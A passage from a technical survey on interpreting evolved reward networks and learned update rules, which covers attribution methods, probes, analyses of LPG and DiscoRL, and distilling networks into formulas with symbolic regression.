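This method requires a new search for every input, and one search in the EvIL experiments scored 19,200 candidate potentials. It takes less compute to keep the finished network, hold one input at a fixed value and train new learners on the result. This measures how much learners depend on that input in this network, whereas a new search measures whether any network needs it.

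### Two correlated inputs

Suppose a forager can smell and see food. Both sensors give its nearness on a scale from 0 to 1, and they always agree. The evolved reward network computes

R = max(smell, 0.8 × sight)

The forager is standing next to food, so both readings are 1 and the reward is 1. The baseline is the case with no food nearby, where both readings are 0.

The gradient is 1 for smell and 0 for sight, because smell is the larger term and a tiny change in sight doesn't affect the reward. Occluding smell lowers the reward from 1 to 0.8, and occluding sight leaves it unchanged. Smell is always the larger term on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients attribute the entire change in reward to smell.

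The Shapley values average what each sensor adds over the two possible orders. If smell comes first, it adds 1 and sight adds 0. If sight comes first, it adds 0.8 and smell adds 0.2. Smell therefore gets (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 and sight gets (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4. Finally, deleting either sensor and repeating the search does not lower fitness, because the search can find a network that uses the other sensor just as well.

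| Method | Smell | Sight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fitness lost after removal and a new search | 0 | 0 |

All these numbers are correct, but the methods compare different situations. The gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes to the current input. Occlusion removes one sensor while the other remains to make up for it. Shapley values also include the case where sight is the only working sensor, and in that case sight is worth 0.8.

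The deeper problem is that the forager never smells food without seeing it. The outer search therefore tested the network only on equal smell and sight readings, and any network that outputs the shared reading would have the same fitness. One such network might output 1 for a smell alone but −3 for visible food without a smell. Its Shapley values would be 2.5 for smell and −1.5 for sight, and a biologist might conclude that the animal dislikes the sight of food. The separate gradients for smell and sight also depend on combinations that never occur, and only their sum, which is 1, follows from the network's output in real situations.

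The remedy is to treat strongly correlated inputs as one. When smell and sight are combined into "nearness of food", the gradient, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley value are all 1. Removing the combined input would show whether the forager needs it. The formula should then contain one variable for food, because the evidence cannot justify separate coefficients for the two sensors.

Another remedy is a version of the Shapley value that uses only real situations. It defines the output for a known set of inputs as the average over the situations that match them. If the forager is next to food half the time and otherwise far from any, the average reward is 0.5 when neither reading is known and 1 once either is known to be 1. Smell and sight then get 0.25 each. However, sight would still get 0.25 if the network were R = smell and ignored sight, because this version measures how much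 an input reveals about the output rather than how much the network uses it.

### Checking an attribution

An attribution map of an image can look convincing even when it has little to do with what the network learned. For example, a map of each pixel's value times its gradient gives no credit to black pixels, whatever the network's weights are, because their value is 0. The map therefore highlights bright objects. In many games those are also the objects that matter, so the map seems to confirm that the network has found them.

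The standard sanity check for a saliency map is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones, usually one layer at a time starting from the output, and recompute the map. If the map barely changes, it mostly reflects the image and the network's architecture. Michaud and colleagues made saliency maps for reward models in gridworlds and Atari games, and maps of evolved rewards need this check as much. One can report the rank correlation between the maps from the trained and randomised networks, averaged over many images.

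A map that passes depends on the weights but could still be wrong about them, so a further check is to occlude the inputs with the most credit and see whether the output changes more than when the same number of random inputs are occluded. Another check is to run the procedure on a network trained to reproduce a known formula. If the method can't find the right variables there, it won't be reliable on a network whose formula is unknown.

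For evolved networks, another check is to repeat the outer search from a different random start. If two networks produce equally fit learners but have different attributions, the difference may be due to chance in the search, so an account of what this kind of learner needs should be based on what the networks have in common.

### Probing for concepts

Some useful variables aren't inputs at all. A network that sees only pixels may compute the distance to an enemy, and "distance" would make a better variable in a formula than any pixel. To look for it, one freezes the network, records its internal activity h in many situations and labels each situation with the true distance c. A probe is a small model g trained to predict the label from the activity by minimising

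Σⱼ (g(hⱼ) − cⱼ)²

A probe must be tested on situations it was not trained on. Fivefold cross-validation divides the data into five parts, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. In a game, each episode should stay within a single part, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a probe trained on one frame and tested on the next can score well by memorizing.

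A good score may reflect the probe's own ability rather than anything the network computes. A large enough probe could use the raw pixels to work out the distance. Control tasks measure this. Suppose a probe predicts whether food is near from the activity of a reward network in the foraging world, which has 36 squares. The control gives each square a fixed label by coin toss and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The coin tosses are unrelated to reward, so the probe can succeed only by memorising squares. Scores of 95% on food and 94% on coin tosses would show little more than that the activity identifies the square. If the coin-toss score were only 60%, the result would be good evidence that the activity represents nearness to food in a simple form. The same probe should also be tried on the raw inputs and on a network with random weights.

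Control tasks cannot show that the network uses the information a probe decodes. For example, suppose a reward network has two internal units, where h₁ is the nearness of food and h₂ is the time of day, and its output is R = 2h₁. A probe would read the time of day perfectly, but a formula for the reward should omit it because the output doesn't depend on h₂.

Finding out whether the network uses a concept requires changing the activity. If a linear probe finds the concept along a direction w of length 1, one can remove that direction,

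h′ = h − (w · h)w

and let the network continue from h′. If the output stays the same, the network doesn't use what the probe found. If it changes, the network uses something along that direction, though this may be a correlated concept. Removing random directions of the same size shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the network at all.

### Early readings of learned rewards and update rules

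In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) used a much simpler analysis, comparing learners with and without a learned reward. They trained the reward with meta-gradients and added it to the game score in 15 Atari games. Learners with the added reward did better in every game, and by more than ten per cent in nine.

They wanted to know whether the network had merely learned to favour certain actions. For each game, they froze the reward and the policy at the end of a good run, played another 100,000 steps, and computed the mean and standard deviation of the learned reward for each action. The reward for most actions varied widely, so it depended on the situation as well as the action. The agent also tended to choose actions with higher average rewards.

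The variation does not show which features of the situation matter, and potential shaping alone could produce it. The link with the agent's choices is also hard to interpret, because the policy learned from this reward while the search was adjusting it to favour actions that raised the score. Since the network outputs a reward for every action, one could compare actions within each situation, which would at least remove anything that depends only on the current state.

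Zheng and colleagues got better evidence from an experiment with simulated robots, in which the task reward arrived only once every 20 steps. In one condition, they trained the policy on the learned reward alone. The robots did about as well as with both rewards in three of five tasks, worse in Hopper, and better in HalfCheetah. The learned reward must therefore have contained information about the task, because a constant bonus for staying alive would have given the robots no reason to move forward.

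In 2020, Oh, Hessel and colleagues, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, extended the search from a reward to a complete update rule, the Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). At each step, LPG receives the reward, whether the episode has ended, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the learner's predictions for the current and next states. These predictions, y, are 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. LPG outputs π̂, which determines how to change the action's probability, and ŷ, a target for the predictions. The learner's weights θ then move in the direction

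E[π̂ ∇ log π(a|s) − α_y ∇D_KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)]

where D_KL measures how far the predictions are from their target and α_y sets how strongly they are corrected. LPG never receives the observation itself, so a formula for it would contain only quantities such as rewards and predictions.

Oh and colleagues then investigated what the predictions meant. They fixed a policy in a grid world and let LPG update only y. Some of the 30 numbers in y became large near positive rewards and spread to neighbouring squares, much as values do. In a test averaged over 128 grid worlds, predictions from two random starting points converged to almost the same numbers, so the predictions did have a stable meaning.

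Next, they trained a small probe to predict the true value of a state from y, and tested it on ten new grid worlds. With LPG's discount of 0.995, the probe was almost as accurate as one given values from TD(λ), a standard method for learning values. With lower discounts, down to 0.9, the probe on y was more accurate.

The comparison at lower discounts was uneven, because one probe received 30 numbers and the other only one. For example, a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps and a reward of 0.951 that arrives now have the same value at a discount of 0.995, but at 0.9 their values are 0.35 and 0.951. A probe given only the value at 0.995 could not distinguish them, while 30 numbers could also encode information about timing. Predictions from an LPG with random weights would have been a useful control.

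The best evidence that the predictions matter comes from LPG-V, a version Oh and colleagues trained separately. It learned how to update the policy but had to use an ordinary value function, and it did much worse than LPG on the training environments. LPG therefore gained something from learning what to predict, although the comparison doesn't show which part of the predictions' content helped.

### DiscoRL

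Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) developed this approach on a much larger scale in DiscoRL. Their loss network, which they call the meta-network, takes short stretches of a learner's experience as input and outputs targets for the policy and for two sets of predictions without assigned meanings. One set depends only on the observation, and the other also depends on the action. The learner also has a conventional action value. The search that produced the Disco57 rule used 57 Atari games, and the search for Disco103 added environments from the ProcGen and DMLab-30 collections.

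Oh and colleagues used most of the methods above. They report that the predictions contain information about large rewards and about the policy's future entropy, which measures how undecided the learner will be between actions. *Nature* published the full study, and *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary on a personal blog, describes several of the results.

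| Finding | Method | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions often spike before large rewards and other important events | Recording them during play | Correlation |
| Predictions depend on different parts of the screen from the policy and the value | Input gradients | Local sensitivity of a trained learner |
| Predictions contain information about large rewards and future entropy | Probes | Correlation |
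| Later predictions affect the targets for earlier ones | Changing the later predictions | Intervention on the meta-network |
| Learners do worse without the predictions | Setting the predictions to zero | Intervention on training |

The gradient maps and probes cover the learner's predictions, not the meta-network that shaped them. A gradient map can show that a prediction responds to part of the screen, but the meta-network might not use that response when it updates the policy. The maps also describe learners in individual games, while a formula for the rule has to work in all of them.

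The probes were three-layer networks, tested by fivefold cross-validation on data from 10 Atari games. They could extract some information more easily from the predictions than from the policy or the value, so the predictions are unlikely to be just a copy of the value function. But the predictions form a long vector, 600 numbers in Disco103, whereas a policy has one probability per action, so a probe receives more input from the predictions. Repeating the test on equally long predictions from an untrained learner would show how much of the advantage is due to length.

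In the experiment on later predictions, changing a prediction at a later step strongly affected the current target, so the meta-network updates earlier predictions partly from later ones. Programmers build this mechanism, called bootstrapping, into many rules by hand, but here the search found it without anyone specifying it.

This type of experiment can lead directly to a formula. In TD(λ), increasing the value k steps ahead by a small amount changes the current target by

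(1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹γᵏ

times that amount. With λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, this weight falls from 0.099 one step ahead to 0.035 ten steps ahead. If the measured effects of later predictions follow a similar curve, a formula of this kind is a good candidate. If the effect depends strongly on what the prediction is, a fixed weight for each step won't be enough.

Performance fell when the predictions were set to zero, which showed that learners depend on them. But zeroing removes all the information in the predictions, so the test cannot show whether learners depend on the information about future entropy. It may also have given the meta-network inputs unlike any it received during the search. Replacing each prediction with one from an unrelated state would keep the inputs realistic while removing their connection to the current state. To test whether learners use the information about future entropy, one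 could remove only the direction that predicts it, then train new learners.

### Interventions on Disco103's memory

Oh and colleagues released the weights of Disco103, but their analysis of predictions and bootstrapping covered Disco57, as Luo (2026) notes in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*. Disco103 also has a memory that lasts for a learner's whole lifetime and changes after every update. Luo studied this memory by intervening on it while keeping the rule's weights fixed.

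One experiment used a version of Catch, a game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. Scores ran from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play. Learners with the normal memory reached 0.974, while those whose memory Luo reset to zero after every update reached 0.790. Learners whose memory Luo froze after the first 400 updates reached 0.951. In this task, a suitable fixed memory provided most of the benefit, so an extracted formula could perhaps replace the memory with a few constants.

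That shortcut, a formula without memory, might work at the original reward scale but fail with smaller rewards. Luo multiplied all rewards in Catch by a constant, from 0.001 to 1,000. Learners with normal memory scored at least 0.8 across the whole range, but with the memory held at zero, they did so only when the constant was 1 or more. In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, however, learners coped with all five reward scales tested, with or without the memory.

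Luo also transferred memories between learners. When rewards were a thousandth of their normal size, learners scored 0.90 with a memory from a learner trained on rewards of that size, and 0.93 if Luo restored the transferred memory after every update. They scored 0.53 with a memory from a learner trained on rewards a million times larger if the memory could keep changing, but only 0.02 if Luo restored it after every update. These results suggest that the memory holds something like a record of reward size, although it could instead record another quantity that changes with reward size.

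Comparisons between rules can mislead when the learners also differ in how much experience they store. When Luo reversed the effects of the actions in Catch, learners trained with Disco103 seemed to recover much better than those trained with DQN, an older method that relearns from stored experience. The advantage disappeared once DQN could store only as much experience as Disco103, so the rule alone did not explain the faster recovery.

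Luo also tried three ways of encoding the learner's value estimates. The learners had nearly perfect scores with all three, from 0.997 to 1.000, but used the available categories differently. A probe result from one encoding may therefore not carry over to another, even when the learners perform equally well.

Researchers can easily give a network's internal signals more definite names than the evidence supports. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), which studies Disco103 in learners that adapt alongside partners, describes Disco103's 600 action-based predictions as forecasts of future values and observations. Oh and colleagues deliberately gave these predictions no such meaning, so the description is a hypothesis that needs testing.

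The same paper has better support for its point that the rule leaves out how a partner would adapt to the learner. Disco103 came from environments whose workings did not adapt to the learner's policy, so the search never rewarded a rule for anticipating such adaptation. An attribution measured in those environments would give no information about partners, and it would be a mistake to assume that a formula based on it covers them.

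### Different algorithms behind the same behaviour

Even a pattern that matches a known algorithm can be misleading. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) re-examined a network that had learned through meta-training to solve a two-stage choice task. Action A₁ usually leads to state S₁ and occasionally to S₂, while A₂ does the opposite. One state is more likely to give a reward, and which state that is changes from time to time.

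Suppose the agent chooses A₁, unexpectedly arrives in S₂ and gets a reward. An agent that repeats rewarded actions will choose A₁ again. One that accounts for the transition probabilities will switch to A₂, which usually leads to S₂. Earlier researchers saw this switch in meta-trained agents and concluded that the agents were using model-based reinforcement learning, meaning that they learned the value of each state and planned with a model of where the actions lead.

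Bayesian inference can produce the same pattern. A Bayesian agent keeps a single belief about which of the two states is currently better, instead of learning a separate value for each. If the better state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, a reward in S₂ and the absence of a reward in S₁ each multiply the odds that S₂ is better by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A model-based learner treats these two events differently, because it updates only the value of the state it visited.

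To distinguish these possibilities, Ji-An and colleagues measured the agent's preference before each choice as

L = log(probability of A₁ / probability of A₂)

and plotted how much L changed after each combination of action, state and reward. The plots resembled those of a Bayesian agent with one belief, not a model-based learner. There was still a small difference. In the Bayesian model, the current preference and the latest event determine the change exactly, but in the trained network the change also depended somewhat on earlier events. A formula for Bayesian inference would be a good approximation to this network but not an exact one.

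The network in this study was an agent rather than a loss network, but the method applies to any network with a small memory. Ji-An and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents whose algorithms they knew. Their tiny networks predicted choices as well as the true algorithms did, and the best ones had the same number of memory variables as those algorithms. In data from animals, networks with one to four memory units often did as well as larger ones.

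They also distilled large networks into small ones. They trained the large network on all the animals together, then trained each small one to match its probabilities for a single animal. For one representative mouse, the small networks needed 350 choices to beat the best conventional model, compared with about 3,000 when trained directly on the choices. A loss network can generate as much training data as needed. One could train small networks with one, two, three or more memory units to match its outputs. The size at which the match stops improving would suggest how many memory variables a formula needs.

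## Fitting a formula with symbolic regression

In ordinary curve fitting, a person chooses the form of an equation and the computer finds its constants. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for both, favouring short equations. Distilling a network this way means running it on many inputs, recording the outputs and searching for an equation that approximates the outputs from the inputs. The number of possible equations grows exponentially with their length, so no search can try more than a small fraction of them. The result therefore depends largely on the choice of inputs, the building blocks allowed in the equation and how the final equation is selected.

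*Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the method on learned update rules. (This is a different team from the Zheng and colleagues who studied learned intrinsic rewards.) The paper's teacher networks were learned optimisers, which turn a model's gradients into changes to its weights. Learned optimisers are closer to loss networks than to reward networks, and they contain nothing about what an agent should pursue. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later adapted the method to a loss network.

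### Choosing what to fit

The search fits whatever numbers it receives, so one should first average the noise out of a reward network's output, and for a loss network fit the slope instead of the loss. Potential shaping needs a term of its own. PySR, a widely used open-source program for symbolic regression, accepts a template for the equation, so one could fix the form

r = g(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

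and let the search fill in g and Φ.

The next step is to use the attributions from the previous section to narrow down the inputs before running the search, which slows down sharply with each extra variable. PySR can also select a given number of inputs automatically using random forests, but it ranks them by how well they predict the output on the supplied data. It could therefore drop an input that matters only during rare events, such as reaching a goal.

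Zheng and colleagues took their input-output pairs from real runs of the learned optimiser. Goldie and colleagues generated synthetic inputs, which required no further simulation and gave more varied data than reinforcement learning, where distributions can be skewed. Real data may cover only a narrow range, while synthetic data can include combinations of inputs that the outer search never tested. Any part of the formula that fits those combinations describes accidental behaviour of the network.

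A reasonable compromise is to record real runs from early and late in training, then draw synthetic inputs from a somewhat wider range while preserving the relationships between variables. For example, if a network receives both a ratio r and log r, drawing r and computing log r from it keeps the two consistent. Reporting R² separately for the real and synthetic inputs shows how well the formula fits each.

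Zheng and colleagues rescaled every input to a variance of 1 so that no variable would dominate because of its units. Readers have to undo the rescaling to interpret the formula in the original units. For example, if the gradients had a standard deviation of 0.001, a coefficient of 0.5 on the rescaled gradient is a coefficient of 500 on the original one.

### Evolving expression trees

PySR stores each candidate formula as a tree. For food × (1 − thirst), the root is the multiplication sign. One branch holds "food", and the other holds a minus sign with "1" and "thirst" below it. The default complexity score is the number of nodes, which is five here. Users can change how much each operator, variable or constant adds to the score, for instance by making a sine count as three nodes.

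*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes how the trees evolve. The program draws a small random group from a population and usually selects the fittest member. It then makes a random change, called a mutation, to a copy of this winner. A mutation might turn the minus sign into a plus, replace "thirst" with "hunger", alter a constant, or add or delete a branch. Less often, the program applies crossover, in which two trees exchange branches. Crossing food × (1 − thirst) with 0.3 − exp(fear) could produce food × exp(fear) and 0.3 − (1 − thirst). New trees replace the oldest ones instead of the worst, which keeps a population from settling too early on one form.

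After many such changes, PySR simplifies the expressions and tunes their constants with a standard numerical optimiser. It doesn't simplify after every mutation because the search can reach some useful equations only through a redundant one. For example, x·x − x·x simplifies to zero, but changing one symbol makes it x·x − x·y. Several populations evolve side by side and exchange members. PySR also penalises expressions of whichever lengths are currently common, so that the search keeps working on both short and long ones.

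The user chooses which operators the formula can contain, and this choice can bias the result without anyone noticing. Zheng and colleagues allowed thirteen operators. They included some, such as division and square roots, because standard optimisers use them, and others, such as tanh, because the teachers use them internally or because they limit large values, as programmers often do by hand. A formula built from these operators will tend to look like a known optimiser that clips its gradients.

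They tested how much this mattered for one teacher by repeating the search without the hyperbolic functions. The best formula went from one containing sinh and asinh, with an R² of 0.54, to one containing a square root of summed squares, with an R² of 0.53. This difference is too small to favor either formula, so neither set of functions is a finding about the network. An operator is worth interpreting only if the fit gets clearly worse without it.

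Familiar symbols may have unusual definitions. Zheng and colleagues redefined √x as the square root of |x| with the sign of x, so that √(−4) is −2 instead of an error.

### Choosing from the curve of error against length

The search returns a list with the most accurate expression found at each complexity. Plotted as error against complexity, this list is called the Pareto front. Suppose a teacher outputs food × (1 − thirst) plus small irregularities with a variance of 0.0004, and both inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The front might look like this:

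| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0490 | – |
| 0.5 × food | 3 | 0.0282 | 0.28 |
| food × (1 − thirst) | 5 | 0.0004 | 2.13 |
| A longer formula | 15 | 0.00025 | 0.05 |
| A still longer formula | 25 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The score measures how much the error falls for each added node:

score = ln(previous error / new error) / (added nodes)

The score peaks at five nodes, where the curve bends sharply. PySR's *API Reference* lists three selection rules. "Accuracy" selects the formula with the lowest error, here the one with 25 nodes. "Score" selects the formula with the highest score, here the one with five. The default, "best", selects the highest-scoring formula among those whose error is within 1.5 times the lowest. That limit is 0.0003 here, which excludes the five-node formula, so the default returns the one with 15 nodes. A reader who sees only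 that result would miss the five-node formula, which is the obvious candidate.

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, met a related problem when they distilled a small language model's arithmetic. For adding two three-digit numbers, the Pareto front contained x₀ + x₁, but the selection rule chose a longer expression with small extra terms. Tan and colleagues interpret such terms as a sign that the model makes systematic errors. They may be right, but the terms could also be an artifact of the search. One could check by testing whether the extra terms predict the model's errors on new sums.

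Goldie and colleagues used the most accurate formula instead of the one PySR preferred, because learners consistently did better with it. Zheng and colleagues found that too much complexity can hurt. They trained an image classifier with formulas of complexity 10, 100 and 200 from the same teacher, and it reached accuracies of 93.5%, 95.4% and 12.0%, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The two results are compatible, because Goldie and colleagues capped their loss formulas at 40 nodes, where overfitting is less of a danger. Goldie and colleagues also tested the current best fit on learners at intervals during the search. If a formula will be used for training, it makes sense to train learners with several candidates from the front.

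*Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* (2026) applied the default rule to policies as well, turning the choices of trained agents in computer algebra into one equation per variable.

### Refitting constants and testing the result

Once the formula's form is settled, its constants should be refitted on the full data. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) adds a useful step: rounding constants to nearby integers or fractions and keeping the rounded version if no formula on the Pareto front is both simpler and more accurate. A coefficient of 0.997 usually becomes 1 this way.

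The first test uses inputs from the same range that the search never saw, a second should use inputs outside that range, and a third should use data from new learners. A formula can also predict better than the network it was fitted to. Tan and colleagues replaced part of a network that predicted a chaotic system with equations, and the equations predicted better than the original network across 200 new trajectories. This improvement is useful for forecasting, but it counts as a mismatch if the goal is to learn what the network computes.

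A formula can also be checked against known constraints without any data. The loss network that Goldie and colleagues distilled outputs a drift, a penalty for changing the policy too much in one update. The network's inputs are computed from the advantage A and the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one. A theoretically valid drift is never negative, and both the drift and its slope with respect to r are zero at r = 1, where the policy has not changed. To steer the search towards valid formulas, Goldie and colleagues included log r and r − 1 as variables, since both are zero at r = 1.

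For a teacher from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the search returned a tangle of nested tanh and minimum operations. When r is near 1 and A is below about 2.3, it reduces to

drift ≈ 4.8 (log r)² if A ≥ −0.03

drift ≈ 2.5 (log r)² / (0.5 − A) if A < −0.03

This formula meets all three conditions. In words, the penalty grows with the square of the change and is heavier for actions that turned out well. The formula for a teacher from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, fails two of the conditions. With A = 1, its slope at r = 1 is about 0.57 instead of zero, and its value at r = 0.9 is negative, about −0.055. Replacing negative values with zero, as the teacher does, would make the formula nonnegative but leave a nonzero slope for r just above 1. The choice of variables made a valid formula more likely but did not guarantee one.

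### Splitting the problem first

*AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) fits a neural network to the data, then tests that network for structure before looking for equations. Someone distilling a teacher can skip the fitting, because the teacher is already a network that can be evaluated on any input.

To test whether two inputs can be combined into one, the program adds the same amount to both and checks whether the output changes. Suppose a reward network receives the positions of the agent and the food. If moving both by the same amount never changes the output, only the difference between the positions matters, and that difference can replace the two inputs. The program tests sums, products and ratios in the same way.

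Another experiment asks whether a function splits into factors. If f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁)h(x₂), then for any reference values c₁ and c₂,

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂)

The program tests whether a function of two inputs is a product of two parts, g and h, that each depend on one input. Take food × (1 − thirst) with food at 0.8 and thirst at 0.5, which gives 0.4, and use reference values of 0.5 for food and 0.2 for thirst. The function gives 0.64 with only thirst at its reference value, 0.25 with only food at its reference value, and 0.4 with both. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.4, which matches the original value. If this holds everywhere, the program solves for g and h separately. It tries polynomials up to the fourth degree on each part, then every expression in order of length. This procedure recovered all 100 equations in a test set from Feynman's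 physics lectures.

A version of the test for sums can detect potential-based shaping. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) passes because it is a function of s′ plus a function of s. Many ordinary rewards also pass, but for pure shaping the function of s′ must equal −γ times the function of s, up to an additive constant.

AI Feynman 2.0 used gradients to detect a wider range of structures than the original AI Feynman. If x₁ and x₂ affect the output only through some combination of the two, the ratio of the output's gradients with respect to x₁ and x₂ doesn't depend on any other input. Testing for this doesn't require knowing the combination.

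Laws of physics often have exact symmetries, but nothing forces an evolved network to have them. Whoever runs the symmetry tests has to decide how large a deviation to ignore, and the right threshold may depend on which inputs are tested. Udrescu and colleagues warn that a fitted network can be quite inaccurate where it has to extrapolate. A teacher network's output is correct by definition, because it is what the formula has to match, but it may have no structure worth finding outside the situations that the outer search covered.

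One can also split a teacher into the components of its architecture and fit a formula to each. Tan and colleagues note that if an output combines two functions and the search needs N candidates for each, fitting them together takes N² candidates, while fitting them separately takes 2N. Their program records a component's inputs and outputs, fits an equation to them, replaces the component with that equation, and can then retrain the rest of the network around it. The results are readable only if each component does a distinct job. Otherwise each equation describes a fragment of a calculation spread over several components. If no short formula fits the whole input range, the program can fit one near a chosen point.

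### Distilling learned optimisers

Zheng and colleagues trained LSTMs, networks that carry a memory from step to step, as optimisers on small problems. They recorded 5,000 examples of the networks' inputs and outputs, then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit them. The search used the latest 20 steps of each input and took about five hours on a laptop processor.

Before using the search on unknown rules, they ran it on known ones, using gradients from training an image classifier. gₜ is the current gradient and gₜ₋₁ is the previous one.

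| Known rule | Formula returned | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent: −0.01gₜ | −0.01gₜ | 1.0 |
| Ten gradients with weights 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 … | Nine gradients with weights 1, 1, 0.81, 0.72, 0.56 … | 0.94 |
| gₜ² + gₜ₋₁ + 2gₜ₋₂ + exp(gₜ₋₄) | 0.997gₜ² + 2 tanh(0.47gₜ₋₁ + gₜ₋₂ − 0.101gₜ₋₉) + 1.0007 + gₜ₋₄ | 0.98 |
| Momentum with decay 0.6 | gₜ + 0.6gₜ₋₁ + 0.35gₜ₋₂ + 0.22gₜ₋₃ + 0.12gₜ₋₄ + 0.05 asinh(gₜ₋₅ + gₜ₋₆) | 0.97 |
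| Adam | A weighted sum of gradients and asinh terms, divided by the root of a sum of squares | 0.89 |

Momentum adds up past gradients with weights that shrink by a constant factor, here 0.6, giving 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and so on. The search found the first five weights almost exactly and merged the next two terms into an asinh term. This term is a rough approximation of the tail, but someone who didn't already know the teacher's formula might look for a reason why the network treats old gradients differently.

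The third row is the most instructive. The target contained exp(gₜ₋₄), and the search returned 1 + gₜ₋₄, even though exp was among the allowed operators. For small g the two are nearly the same:

| g | exp(g) | 1 + g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 3 |
| −2 | 0.135 | −1 |

At g = 2 the formula gives less than half the true value, and at −2 it has the wrong sign. The tanh term also fails away from zero. It is close to gₜ₋₁ + 2gₜ₋₂ for small gradients but can never exceed 2, so when both gradients are 2 it gives about 1.99 instead of the target's 6.

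None of this shows in the R² of 0.98, which suggests that large gradients were rare in the data. If the inputs had been independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, replacing exp(g) with 1 + g would by itself have limited R² to about 0.76. The formula holds only over the range sampled. If a reward network has only received inputs with mild danger, a straight line could fit its outputs well and still miss a steep penalty, so the formula should always come with the range of each input.

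The checks also depend on the data. When Zheng and colleagues distilled Adam from runs on two smaller problems, R² was only 0.25 and 0.31. On the same problems, formulas distilled from the LSTM that received raw gradients had an R² of 0.46 and 0.54. R² rose to 0.93 and 0.94 for a type of LSTM that received gradients already divided by their recent size, as Adam does internally. These inputs already included the hard part of the calculation, so the search didn't have to find it. Formulas for such teachers were also shorter, though part of their complexity had just moved into the variable definitions.

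One formula for the raw-gradient teacher still needs interpretation after the search has finished. It gives a step size of 0.013 exp(−0.835 asinh(t)), where t is the step number. For large t, asinh(t) is close to ln(2t), so the step size is roughly 0.0073/t^0.835, which shrinks as training goes on. The teacher received only gradients, so t must stand in for something that its memory tracks.

The main distilled rule came from the best-performing teacher, which had three kinds of processed gradient as inputs. It is

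update = −Σ w · γ tanh(x/γ)

where the sum runs over the three inputs x at each recent step, w is a separate weight for each, and γ sets the size at which the rule starts to limit large values. (This γ is not the discount factor.) The rule is a weighted sum of recent gradients with the extremes cut down, and its R² against the teacher was 0.88.

Zheng and colleagues then used the formulas in place of their teachers to train a small image classifier, of a size not used to train the optimisers. Replacing one raw-gradient teacher with its formula raised the final loss from 0.19 to 0.33. The loss rose from 0.12 to 0.14 for a teacher that received normalised gradients, and from 0.08 to 0.09 for the best teacher. The spread between runs was about 0.05 in that last case, so the difference is well within the noise, and the best formula passed this test of training fidelity on a small task.

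A later result is more striking but is weaker evidence about the teacher. A much larger classifier trained with the main rule reached 95.4% accuracy, against 95.3% for the best tuned version of gradient descent in the same comparison. But Zheng and colleagues had first retrained the rule's constants on the large task. Refitting constants to improve performance produces a new optimiser that started from the teacher, rather than the more faithful formula that comes from refitting them to the teacher's outputs. Before the retraining, versions of the rule from three different training problems reached between 91.3% and 94.4%.

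The raw-gradient teacher did worse at every stage. Training it on three problems produced three formulas with different structures, one similar to Adam. The formulas reached 13.4%, 70.0% and 83.2% on the large task, and retraining the constants barely helped. The teacher may have learned three different rules. But where R² is near 0.5, the data are also consistent with many formulas, and the search may have stopped at different ones. Running the search several times on one fixed teacher would help distinguish the two explanations. The best teacher gave the same form on all three problems and with different random seeds.

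### Teachers with a memory

A window of past steps lets the search treat a recurrent network as an ordinary function, but it multiplies the number of variables. Zheng and colleagues' first teacher had one input, so 20 steps gave 20 variables. Goldie and colleagues used a version of the Learned Policy Gradient with 19 inputs, so the same window would give 380. They judged this infeasible and did not attempt symbolic distillation of any recurrent teacher.

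The 20-step window also excludes anything older. With momentum, the share of the total weight that lies beyond 20 steps is β²⁰, where β is the decay. That share is almost zero for β = 0.6, 12% for 0.9 and 82% for 0.99. A formula limited to this window could not capture momentum with β = 0.99 or a lifetime memory like that of Disco103.

It would be more natural to fit the memory itself. Momentum with a decay of 0.99 is a short formula once it may refer to its own previous value:

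mₜ = 0.99mₜ₋₁ + gₜ

After distilling a tiny network as Ji-An and colleagues did, one could search for an equation for each memory unit that gives its next value from the current values and inputs. Small errors would build up from step to step, so the test has to apply the equations over a full training run, not just one update at a time.

### Language models in the search

Much recent work tries to guide the search with a language model, though systems differ in how much they leave to it. *SymbolicLM* (2026) trains a model to write the equation directly from the data, with rewards for valid syntax, similar structure and numerical fit. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), language models only choose the variables, operators and depth for PySR, and the system uses fixed numerical rules to judge whether a result counts as progress. *InsightSR*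 (2026), which also uses a language model to narrow the search, scored 80% on one part of a standard benchmark where the previous best was 50%. *L2G-SR* (2026) reports the best results in all five parts of that benchmark among the methods it compared.

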